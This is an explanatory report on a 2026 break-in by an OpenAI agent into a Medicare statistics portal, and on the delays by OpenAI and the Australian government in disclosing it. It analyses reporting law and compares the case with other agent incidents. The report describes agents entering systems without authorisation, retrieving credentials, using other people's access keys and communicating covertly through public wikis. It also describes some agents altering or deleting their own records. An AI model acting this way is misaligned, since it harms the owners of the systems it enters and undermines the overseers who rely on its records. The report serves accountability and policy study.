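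The next four days are harder to understand. By Tuesday evening the agency knew that the flaw was real, and OpenAI had admitted in writing that a model had used it to read internal files. Yet the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute only learned of the breach around Saturday 19 September. So did the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who leads the government's response to major cyber incidents, and the National Office of Cyber Security, which supports the coordinator.

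Services Australia can look after its own systems, but it can't easily tell what is happening on other governments' websites. The National Office of Cyber Security is better placed to find out. After a large data breach at MediSecure, a company that handled electronic prescriptions, the office led an evaluation that drew on federal, state and territory governments and the health industry, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *MediSecure Evaluation Report*.

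That wider view would have been useful in September. OpenAI has said that on 10 September, the day it wrote to Services Australia, it also told the Victorian health department about its agents' activity. It told the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September (Bot Mutiny lists the dates). Anyone who had seen the first two messages together would have realised that the problem went beyond one flaw in one portal. By the time the coordinator heard about the Medicare breach, OpenAI had contacted agencies of three governments.

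Slow escalation may also have deprived the government of a chance to question OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in person. Richard Marles met Altman in September but, depending on the date, may not yet have known about the breach.

The Medicare breach was unusual because an AI agent had broken into a government server without anyone telling it to. The agency could see that without finishing a forensic investigation, and it could have phoned the Prime Minister's office once it had confirmed the flaw. There is a case for not telling the office about every security problem. Australian businesses and government bodies reported 1,113 data breaches in 2024, about three a day, according to ANAO, and agencies have to deal with most such problems themselves. The Medicare breach may have looked minor by comparison, since there was no sign that anyone's medical records had been taken.

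### The last five days

Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, a week after confirming the flaw and 11 days after reading the email. Of all the steps, this one most obviously could have come sooner. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, and it held the transcript of the agent's run, the most direct record of what the agent did. The agency had only its own logs from June and the five-paragraph email.

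Staff may have wanted to examine the server and form their own view before speaking to the company responsible, particularly if they thought the police might become involved. But the agency could have asked OpenAI for the evidence without accepting the company's interpretation, then checked OpenAI's account against its own findings. If 22 September was also the first time the agency replied to OpenAI, its reply came three business days after its published target for confirming receipt.

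Meanwhile, the tabled messages show that government staffers were worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. They had reason to worry, because OpenAI had already published a technical report on the Hugging Face breach and was now telling other organisations about its agents, and any of those organisations might have spoken to a journalist. A Services Australia web page asks people who report a weakness not to share the details without written permission, but OpenAI may not have felt bound by that request. The agency had not yet spoken to OpenAI about the details of the breach or who would announce them.

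An announcement by OpenAI would have embarrassed the government. It might also have been bad for the public, because people would have heard that an AI agent had broken into a Medicare website, and ministers could not have told them whether their records were safe. The staffers' concern suggests that the government expected to make the breach public and wanted to choose when.

The government chose a prominent moment to disclose the breach. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) appeared at 7.14 am in Canberra on 24 September, which was late afternoon the previous day in New York, where Albanese was attending the United Nations General Assembly. AI was topical there, and on the day of the announcement the trade publication iTnews also carried a story about AI leaders warning the UN of security risks.

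Three days later, The Queenslander ran a news agency report headlined *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026). By then more cases had emerged, and Albanese was saying that they reinforced the need for global standards on AI. The Medicare breach was a vivid example to take to an international meeting, so it is fair to ask whether he held it back for that purpose.

Albanese's office knew of the breach for at most five of the 14 days, so his choice of timing cannot explain more of the delay than that. Services Australia was still asking OpenAI for basic information on 22 September, so the government had heard from both its own investigators and the company for only about two days before he spoke. The General Assembly may have determined which day he spoke, and it put him in the same city as Altman, but it probably added little to the delay.

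### Whether the government should have spoken sooner

The best reason for waiting was that Services Australia did not yet know how far the agent had got. The agency holds personal information on more than 27 million people, according to the ANAO. Its staff had to search the records of other systems for signs that the agent had moved from the portal into one that holds some of that information. An announcement before that search had made progress would have alarmed many people without giving them anything they could do about it. By 24 September, Albanese could say that the evidence pointed to no wider compromise.

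The other reasons for waiting stopped applying earlier. The agency had confirmed OpenAI's claim by 15 September, so there was little risk of announcing a breach that had not happened. It also made sense to fix the flaw before publicizing it, since other people might have gone looking for it. But repairs were under way by the 14th, and if they were taking too long, the agency could have switched the portal off. That would have delayed researchers' statistics but not Medicare payments, which do not depend on the portal.

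However, it is not clear who would have benefited from an earlier announcement. People usually need to hear about a data breach quickly so they can change a password or watch their bank account for fraud. The portal's visitors had no accounts, and the government did not believe the agent had reached any personal information. An ordinary patient lost very little by hearing the news on 24 September instead of 16 September.

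The people who run other websites had more to gain from earlier disclosure. If OpenAI's agents had visited their systems too, they needed to know before deleting their June logs. The clearest example is the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, whose systems the agent had tried first. OpenAI did not inform the institute until 24 September, the day of the announcement. A confidential warning on 15 September would have given it nine more days to investigate. The Signals Directorate could have sent such a warning to every federal agency without a press conference, so this supports telling other agencies early more than it supports telling the public early.

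There is still a democratic argument for speaking sooner, because the portal belongs to the public and parliament can't question ministers about a breach it hasn't heard of. Albanese spoke before the government had the whole story. The Signals Directorate was still investigating, and three other government systems were potentially affected, as Hollingworth reported. Albanese said only what the government believed so far, and he could have done the same several days earlier, provided the first checks had already come back clean.

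Early coverage focused more on OpenAI's conduct than on the government's. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), an Associated Press story, led with Albanese's complaint that the company took too long. Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026), an AFP story, drew attention to the public inbox. Only Payman's request, two months later, revealed how long the government had known before the public did.

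The government could be accused of inconsistency, since it criticised OpenAI for waiting while gathering facts and then did some of the same itself. But OpenAI's agent had caused the breach and OpenAI had the transcript, whereas Services Australia had to work out what had happened on its own server 12 weeks earlier. That difference justifies the days the agency spent investigating, but not the time the email went unread, the quiet weekend, or the four days between confirming the flaw and telling the Prime Minister's office.

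By a rough estimate, those lapses delayed the announcement by about a week. Suppose staff had found the email on Thursday afternoon, sent it straight to the operation centre, and telephoned the Prime Minister's office as soon as they had confirmed the flaw. Working at the pace they actually did once they had started, they would have made that call on Friday 11 or Saturday 12 September. If the government had then taken the same five days to prepare, Albanese could have made his announcement on 16 or 17 September. These dates are optimistic, because some of the checks on other systems may have needed the full two weeks.

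## Was OpenAI legally required to report sooner?

OpenAI was almost certainly not required to report sooner under Australian law, and probably not under any other country's. Australian reporting laws apply to organisations that hold personal information, run critical infrastructure or pay a ransom, and OpenAI did none of these things in connection with the portal. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws specifically for AI developers, but these mostly concern deaths, serious injuries and other severe harm. The closest to applying is an EU code of practice that gives developers five days to report a serious cyberattack involving their model, though it is debatable whether the code covered this breach.

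Most reporting laws are designed for break-ins by criminals, who will never report anything, so they put the duty to report on the organisation that was broken into. That organisation usually finds out first, but in the Medicare case, OpenAI knew about the break-in for weeks before Services Australia did.

### The Notifiable Data Breaches scheme

Australia's general law on data breaches is the Notifiable Data Breaches scheme, part of the Privacy Act 1988, which has applied to breaches since 22 February 2018. It covers federal agencies and most organisations with an annual turnover above 3 million Australian dollars, according to *Notifiable data breach (NDB) scheme*, a guide from the national privacy regulator, the OAIC. A foreign company comes under the scheme if it carries on business in Australia. OpenAI very probably does, because it sells its products there.

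An organisation must notify the regulator and the people at risk of a breach when three conditions hold. First, someone has gained unauthorised access to personal information that the organisation holds, or the organisation has lost or disclosed such information. Second, the breach is likely to cause serious harm to at least one of the people concerned. Third, the organisation has been unable to prevent that harm, for example by remotely wiping a lost laptop.

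On the evidence so far, the Medicare breach does not meet the first condition, because neither OpenAI nor the government has found that the agent reached personal information. OpenAI later listed credentials among the things its model retrieved, which leaves the question partly open. A server's password or access key does not usually contain information about an individual, but it may give access to a system that does. Nobody has reported that this happened.

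Even if the agent had copied a thousand patients' records, OpenAI would probably have had no duty under the scheme to report it. The *Privacy Act 1988*, as published by AustLII, a free online library of Australian law, ties the duty to information that an organisation "holds" and to a breach "of" that organisation. Services Australia held the records, so it would have had to report the breach, but it could not have started until its staff read OpenAI's email on 11 September.

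A copy of the records in OpenAI's own files would complicate this a little. Under the scheme, an organisation holds information if it possesses or controls a record containing it. OAIC gives the example of a market research company that interviews people from a client's list and then makes its own record of their details. Only the research company has duties if someone later breaks into the new record. By the same reasoning, OpenAI would have had to report a later leak of its copy, but not the act of making it. (Taking the records without permission could well have broken other parts of the Privacy Act.)

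*Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, an article by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, seems to take a different view. It suggests that a provider of AI services that causes a notifiable breach generally has to supply the details. That makes sense for a provider that stores a customer's data under contract, since both then hold the information, but it is harder to apply to OpenAI, whose agent came to the portal as an ordinary visitor.

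The scheme's deadlines are also fairly generous. An organisation that suspects a notifiable breach must take all reasonable steps to assess it within 30 days of becoming aware of the grounds for suspicion, according to AustLII's text of the act. Once it has reasonable grounds to believe a notifiable breach has occurred, it must notify "as soon as practicable", according to the law firm JWS (2024).

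OpenAI sent its email on 10 September, one day before the end of a 30-day period counted from its internal record of 12 August. So even if the scheme had covered OpenAI, the company could have argued that it was just in time. A court might not have agreed, because the act also requires the assessment to be "expeditious" and OpenAI already had the transcript of what its model had done. A&O Shearman's *Privacy Act wakeup call* describes the first civil penalty under the act, 5.8 million Australian dollars against the pathology company Australian Clinical Labs. The law firm interprets the judgment to mean that delayed or partial notification is not enough.

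### Critical infrastructure and ransoms

The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which covers assets such as power stations, ports and water systems, sets much shorter deadlines. Whoever is responsible for such an asset must report a cyber incident within 12 hours of becoming aware of it if the impact is significant, and within 72 hours in less serious cases. A website of aggregate statistics probably isn't critical infrastructure. Even if the portal did count, the duty to report would have fallen on Services Australia, which runs it.

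The reporting duty in the Cyber Security Act 2024 did not apply to this breach because nobody demanded a ransom. Since 30 May 2025, the act has required businesses that pay a ransom after a cyberattack to report it within 72 hours of the payment. The act also restricts how the government may use information that companies volunteer to the National Cyber Security Coordinator about a significant incident. OpenAI might have used that route in August, but the act did not require it to.

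Services Australia had faced a similar gap before. After the 2022 data thefts at the telecommunications company Optus and the health insurer Medibank, it made plans for breaches at other organisations that expose Medicare numbers. In those plans, the agency acknowledged that it had no legal power to make the other organisations share information, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. Federal auditors recommended that the government consider ways to ensure the agency was told promptly. Their proposal would not have helped in June, because it concerned government identifiers and there is no evidence that the agent obtained any. But officials knew before the Medicare breach that the agency relied on other organisations to report some kinds of incident voluntarily.

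### California and New York

In California, where OpenAI is based, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. As enacted, it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that OpenAI's largest models very probably exceed. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

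The act's definition of a critical safety incident covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over 1 billion US dollars in damage, from a single incident;
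- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The Medicare breach was arguably a loss of control, but it did not injure anyone, and there is no sign that this agent tried to deceive OpenAI. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face investigation had tried to alter their own records, which better fits the description of deception, but a lawyer could still dispute whether that behaviour showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

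New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline, 72 hours, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so it could not have applied. The bill that the state legislature passed in June 2025 covered more kinds of incident than the final law, including a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the incident gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Medicare breach might have met that description. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul then brought the act much closer to California's law, so it would probably not cover a similar breach next year.

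### The European Union

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Commission has been able to fine them for failing to do so since 2 August 2026, ten days before the date of OpenAI's internal record.

The portal breach does not meet the act's definition of a serious incident, which is one that leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or an infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

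The more specific deadlines are in the code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI signed it in 2025. The code allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to health or property. It allows five days for a "serious cybersecurity breach", which expressly includes cyberattacks. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

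The Medicare breach could reasonably be called serious in this sense, since the model ran commands on a government server, read internal settings and retrieved credentials. But the Australian government called the impact minor, and it is unclear whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report the breach. The code spells out duties under the AI Act, so it may not cover a breach that caused none of the harms the act lists. The act also largely exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and this was an internal model in training or evaluation. A cautious lawyer might have advised OpenAI to report the breach anyway, but not reporting it would be hard to call a clear violation.

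A prompt report to regulators in the European Union or California might not have reached the Australian government. The American and European laws are meant to inform regulators about dangerous models, and none of them requires a developer to warn the owner of a system its model has entered.

### What a deadline would have changed

The table applies three deadlines from the laws above to a hypothetical law requiring OpenAI to notify Services Australia directly. Each deadline runs from OpenAI's internal record of 12 August.

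| Deadline | Borrowed from | Notice due | Email late by | Days from breach to notice, if OpenAI had met the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | New York's RAISE Act | Saturday 15 August | 26 days | 57 |
| 5 days | EU code of practice | Monday 17 August | 24 days | 59 |
| 15 days | California's SB 53 | Thursday 27 August | 14 days | 69 |

OpenAI would have missed all three deadlines by at least two weeks. These figures are the most favourable to the company because they assume the latest possible date for its record, 12 August. If OpenAI learned of the breach on 1 August, each deadline would have fallen 11 days earlier, and the email would have been 25 to 37 days late.

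Any of these deadlines would have shortened the delay, but even under the strictest, Services Australia would have learned of the breach after 57 days instead of 83. A law requiring notice within an hour of discovery would still have left the agency uninformed for the first 54 days, because OpenAI had not yet found the breach. If OpenAI had not searched its old runs, the reporting period might never have begun.

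It can also be hard to say when a company became aware of an incident, particularly when AI models do much of the reviewing. A model might flag a run on Monday, an engineer might read it on Thursday, and a manager might accept a week later that it was a break-in. The reporting deadline in SB 53 runs from "discovering" an incident, and the one in the EU code runs from becoming aware of the model's involvement. Under either wording, a company could honestly defend more than one date, and it would prefer the latest.

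Organisations also miss legal deadlines. According to iTnews, federal auditors found that Services Australia had reported 165 notifiable breaches to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25. In 117 cases, the agency had known about the breach for at least 50 days before reporting it. The comparison with OpenAI's 29 days is rough, because assessing the harm to individual customers may take longer than describing what an agent did to a server. But unlike OpenAI, the agency was legally required to report. Companies have much shorter deadlines under the critical infrastructure rules, and JWS's *Digital Bytes* (2025) reports that half of the notifications from the food and water sectors were late in 2023–24.

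### Do AI companies overlook the rules they already have?

At an online event that White reported on in October, Australia's Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, said that AI companies calling for more regulation "don't know the extent to which they are regulated already". She described "a bit of a disregard" for existing frameworks and said that cybersecurity rules were directly relevant to events at the leading AI companies.

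In its September apology, OpenAI called the breach part of "an emerging global challenge" and offered to help Australia develop practical approaches to disclosing such behaviour. This implies that the industry had no clear standard to follow. Information Age reports that the company also told the parliamentary committee it would welcome mandatory reporting.

On the duty to notify Services Australia, the laws mostly support OpenAI, and so does the Australian government's response. In November the government accepted the recommendations of a review it had commissioned after the breach, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government would have little reason to consider such a duty if OpenAI had already been under one. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review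 Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out that the recommendation does not itself create a duty, and the government does not plan to introduce its AI safety law until 2027.

Kind's criticism was about AI companies in general, and it applies more convincingly to the break-in than to the delay. The Privacy Act requires companies to take reasonable steps to protect the personal information they hold, and Australian criminal law has long prohibited entering computer systems without permission. Neither has an exception for AI. If OpenAI's staff had kept those laws in mind, they would have sent the transcript to the company's lawyers in August instead of handling the breach as a technical matter. Even then, the company might not have sent its email any earlier, because lawyers sometimes advise their clients to say less.

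OpenAI had signed a code with a five-day deadline for reporting serious cyberattacks. It could have used that deadline as a guide for when to tell Services Australia, without first settling whether the code strictly applied.

### Possible criminal charges

Whether anyone committed a crime depends on how the agent got into the portal, not on when OpenAI reported it. When Anthony Albanese announced the breach, he said the government would take advice on bringing in the Australian Federal Police. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the government's inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

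Sparke Helmore's article, which predates news of the Medicare breach, identifies two offences in the federal Criminal Code that could apply when an AI model enters a system. Section 478.1 covers unauthorised access to or modification of restricted data. Section 477.2 covers unauthorised modification of data more generally. The Medicare agent read internal files and wrote to the server, so its actions resemble both.

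Prosecutors would also have to prove a guilty state of mind, which is much harder. Under section 478.1, a person must intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised. Section 477.2 requires the person to be at least reckless about whether the change will impair the data or the computer, and a trivial test file is weak evidence of that. An AI agent is not a legal person, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have told this one to break in. Sparke Helmore expected intent to be hard to prove when a model acts on its own, and expected gathering evidence across borders to make it harder.

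Lawyers might also dispute whether the data was "restricted", which requires a system that controls access to it. The portal had no login, although it did block the agent several times and did not offer its internal settings to visitors. A prosecutor could also argue that OpenAI's culture tolerated the offence, which the Criminal Code allows a court to treat as fault. In May, OpenAI staff had seen agents getting around restrictions, which would support that argument. But those agents did so inside OpenAI's own network, which is weak evidence that the company tolerated break-ins elsewhere.

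The government was still considering whether the breach had violated Australian law when Kwon testified on 6 October. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian reported on 10 November that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties. Several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a journalist asked Albanese that day whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, and that he did not answer directly. The government has released the review's recommendations but not its findings.

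## How does the delay compare with other agent incidents of 2026?

OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about the breach after finding it. No other developer is known to have taken as long to report a break-in by its agents in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took three days. OpenAI took at most 54 days to find the breach, which was less unusual. Anthropic took at least 85 days to find one of its incidents and at least six months to find another.

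### The incidents side by side

Most of the other incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, which measure how well a model can hack by having it break into a mock system. Some tests built by Irregular, a contractor for several AI developers, had a live internet connection by mistake, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google entered real organisations' systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given its agents internet access.

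In the German wiki case, by contrast, OpenAI's agents used as a message board a website that anyone could edit, and swapped answers to research questions there. Satter and Seetharaman's Reuters story, *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, described this kind of behaviour as closer to spam than to hacking.

The table uses each organisation's own account where there is one. For Google, the first public account was a Wall Street Journal story. Google confirmed the story, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026). For Meta, the first public account was a CNN report in August that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during a test. The dates are in US or UK time, except those for Medicare.

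| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | Notice to those affected | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, Albanese |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, 20 July | 20 July | 16 July, Hugging Face |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | About two months, including June | Moderators, June; OpenAI, date unknown | None to the wiki's host by 9 September | 4 September, outside researchers and Reuters |
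| Irregular's test (OpenAI) | Unknown | Irregular, by 29 July | Unknown, but by 4 August | 4 August, OpenAI |
| First three incidents (Anthropic) | April or later | Anthropic, 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July, Anthropic |
| Fourth incident (Anthropic) | January | Anthropic, August | Unknown, but by 9 September | 9 September, Anthropic |
| AISI's test (Anthropic and OpenAI models) | 25–28 July | AISI, 28 July | GitHub before 4 August; others unknown | 4 August, AISI |
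| Three companies (Google) | May | Unknown | Unknown | 18 September, Wall Street Journal |
| One company (Meta) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | August, CNN |

These cases are too few, and too closely connected, to establish a typical delay. Anthropic started searching for incidents because OpenAI had disclosed the one involving Hugging Face. On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular what it had found, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI about an incident involving OpenAI's models. All four of Anthropic's incidents, Google's, and one of OpenAI's came from tests built by Irregular, so they are not independent evidence about how the three developers behave.

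The table also leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet. Some of those will have gone unnoticed for longer than the ones listed, so an average of the listed delays would probably be too low. Anthropic's cases still show that a developer can warn the affected organisations within days, while it is still investigating.

### Organisations that noticed for themselves

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and disclosed it three days after it ended. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that an autonomous AI system had got into part of the company's network. By then the company had closed the flaw and reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know which model was responsible.

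Neither did OpenAI, which was a Hugging Face customer. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Three days later, after an alert on its own network, OpenAI found evidence that its agents might have been the intruders. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the next day.

That is far quicker than 29 days, but OpenAI had little to gain by waiting. Unlike Services Australia, Hugging Face was already looking for the culprit. Its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server, so it would probably have identified OpenAI before long.

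A lesser-known incident better shows how fast OpenAI can report a flaw. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over its internal software server, and it reported the flaw to the software's maker, JFrog, the next day. Its email to Services Australia was also written as a report of a flaw, but took at least four weeks longer. That email had to admit that OpenAI's model had entered a government server. OpenAI could report the JFrog flaw without admitting that it had harmed anyone else, because the agents had broken into its own system.

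People also noticed agents that acted in public. The German wiki's moderators were deleting the agents' pages in June, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). In the AISI test, an agent proposed malicious code to an open-source software project, and the volunteer reviewer rejected it. A Claude model uploaded a harmful package to a public software repository, which automatically removed it after about an hour.

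People who noticed the activity could not necessarily tell who was behind it. The wiki's moderators had the best clue, since about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but anyone can choose such a name.

Services Australia's failure to spot the Medicare agent was not exceptional. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company made contact with two of the three organisations affected by its first incidents, and that neither had detected anything. Hugging Face did detect the attack on its systems, but that attack was more noticeable, with many thousands of actions over several days, and Hugging Face had AI tools sorting its security alerts.

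### Developers that searched their own records

Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. It found transcripts that suggested a problem and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By Friday it had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It sent notices to Irregular and the three affected organisations on Monday and published its account on Thursday 30 July.

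OpenAI's review took about three weeks from 20 July to reach the Medicare breach. Much of the difference from Anthropic's review probably comes from where the two companies looked. Anthropic at first searched only cybersecurity tests, where break-ins were most likely. That search would have missed the Medicare run, because the agent was researching spending on skin medicines. OpenAI had to search a much larger and more varied set of runs, which is a fair excuse for taking longer to find the breach but does not explain the 29 days that followed.

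Anthropic's quick search missed a group of transcripts that included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found that break-in in August, while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first automated scan picked out 9.2 million for a Claude model to review, and the company found no further cases as serious as the first four.

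Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts from tests like these, and only after the tests had finished, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). That helps explain why the January incident went unnoticed for so long. OpenAI was in a similar position in June, when it stored a record of the Medicare run but apparently did not read it.

OpenAI had also brought in outside reviewers from the research groups METR and Redwood Research. But Nolan reports that the company limited their work to roughly the week of the Hugging Face breach in July, so they would not have examined the Medicare run. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the period of its incidents and runs for an initial eight weeks.

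The three-day figure for Anthropic needs some caution because the company handled its first three incidents together. The figure therefore reflects one decision to send notices quickly, made in a week when the whole industry was watching OpenAI. Anthropic has said that it notified everyone affected by the fourth incident, but not when. It found that incident in August and disclosed it on 9 September, so the notice could have taken between about a day and 39 days. If it took close to 39 days, Anthropic may have been slower than OpenAI was with Medicare.

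Reporting quickly also made Anthropic's first account somewhat less accurate. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as people intend. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away signs that the systems were real. Anthropic said its wish to disclose promptly had limited its first analysis. The September account also includes one model's deletion of records, which the July post did not mention.

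The affected organisations were better off with an early, imperfect warning because they could start checking their systems in July. OpenAI waited longer and still made a mistake about credentials.

AISI found its incident much faster. According to its *Incident Report*, security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped the runs within an hour. The agents had been misbehaving for at most three days, and AISI admits that monitoring designed for the test could have caught them sooner. It attributed 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model and two to an OpenAI model.

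AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the alert and one day before going public. It told GitHub, the code-sharing site where much of the activity took place, before publishing its report. These delays were short compared with the one in the Medicare case, though AISI had only 122 runs to examine.

In its own account of the AISI and Irregular incidents, published on 4 August, OpenAI (2026) promised to review its approach to outside testing and establish "clearer incident-notification and escalation processes". Its security team had a record of the Medicare breach by 12 August at the latest. The promise applied only to tests run by other organisations, but it shows that people at OpenAI were already thinking about how to report incidents when the company found the breach.

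### Journalists and outside researchers

The Nightingale Collective, an independent research group, exposed the wiki episode on 4 September. It had found about 17,000 posts on DseWiki, a German site for programmers that had received around 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The group reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history. It noticed that the agents stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and concluded that OpenAI's staff had probably discovered them.

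Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about the episode for weeks but kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them not to talk about it. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It did not say when it had learned of the episode, so outsiders cannot calculate the delay.

OpenAI responded publicly on 5 September. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its "misalignment disclosure practices need to expand". OpenAI argued that the industry had no clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour during training and testing, and promised to publish a framework within weeks. Thomas Larsen, one of the Nightingale researchers, told Axios that OpenAI should have reported the episode immediately (*Researchers playing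 rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, 2026).

The statement was about telling the public how models behave. OpenAI seems to have neglected the separate task of warning the website's owner here. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters on 9 September that OpenAI had not contacted him. By then the company had reported the episode to the European Commission, which confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report but would not say when.

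OpenAI emailed Services Australia on the morning of 9 September, San Francisco time, four days after promising more transparency. In the story by Satter and Seetharaman, published that day, the company said its continuing review had found nothing else as serious or as large as the Hugging Face breach. That was probably true, because the Medicare breach was much smaller. But few readers would have guessed that OpenAI had known about a break-in at a government website for at least four weeks. The wiki story may have prompted the email, or OpenAI may already have planned to write that week.

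Google's incidents took longer to become public than the Medicare breach. Its Gemini models entered three companies' systems in May, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026), which carried the Wall Street Journal's story. The story appeared on 18 September, at least 110 days later. TechSpot, in the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), accused Google of keeping the incidents quiet for months. That may be unfair, because it is unclear when Google found out. It could have known by early August, since OpenAI said on 4 August that Irregular had communicated about related incidents at other developers.

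After the wiki report, volunteers looked for more traces of the same agents. They searched other sites for usernames and phrases from the wiki, and for activity related to the same obscure questions, such as one about cancer rates in Iowa. Some traces led to Microsoft cloud servers, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 further sites, and Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective counted 23. Axios reported that another group counted at least 14, but noted that most of the finds were small and that much of the evidence had not been independently confirmed.

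One find resembled the Medicare case. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported that agents had used other people's access keys to get figures from an FBI crime-statistics site. The researchers stressed that the agents had not hacked a private FBI database. Still, there was public evidence two weeks before Albanese's announcement that agents had got around controls on a government statistics site.

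Outsiders could find these cases because the agents had left messages or log entries on public pages. The Medicare agent's test file was on Services Australia's server, where volunteers probably would not have found it.

Moon (2026), in *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website*, noted on 24 September that researchers and Albanese had revealed more cases. Some coverage dated the earliest attempts to March, but there is little evidence for that. The activity Yoon described ran from May to July, and the attempts the research lab Transluce identified on Australian and American sites took place in May and June. OpenAI's technical report also starts its account of misbehaving agents in May.

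Cormac Slade Byrd of the Nightingale Collective told Fortune that some activity came before the period in the group's first report, but he gave no date. One wiki account was called OAIResearchMar26, which looks like a reference to March 2026. An agent may have been active that month, but the account name alone does not prove it.

### The three other Australian systems

When Albanese announced the Medicare breach, the government was looking into three other systems that might be affected. They were almost certainly those of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department, the three agencies OpenAI named alongside Services Australia in its apology four days later.

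OpenAI has described what its models did at each of the three agencies. The agencies' own findings are less clear, so the accounts of these cases rely mainly on OpenAI's statements.

OpenAI found the activity in mid-August. It notified the Victorian department about four weeks later, the New South Wales bureau after about five weeks and the institute after nearly six. The institute's delay is the easiest to defend because OpenAI did not think its agents had done anything there that the public could not. OpenAI took longer to notify the New South Wales bureau than Services Australia, even though its model had obtained internal information from the bureau's system.

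## What does the delay show about relying on developers to report?

The Australian government relied on OpenAI to discover and disclose the breach. OpenAI eventually did both, and there is no evidence that the government would otherwise have found out. But OpenAI also decided how long to investigate, how to describe the breach and whom to tell, and nobody outside the company could check those decisions at the time. The case supports having developers search their own records, but it gives governments little reason to let them decide when to report and what to say.

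The argument against relying on developers to report is that they hold most of the records of what their agents did, and they decide which events count as incidents and when and whom to tell. Reporting has downsides for them, and much of the harm from silence falls on other people. A developer could therefore report late or not at all, and outsiders would struggle to notice. The Medicare case supports some parts of this argument better than others.

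### Who holds the evidence

Stone (2026) wrote *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* about the breach after speaking to people inside the government. He concluded that AI companies hold "almost all the evidence" an affected organisation needs. In his view, this gives them great power over the response and a chance to obscure who is liable for the agent's instructions, its actions and any safeguards that failed.

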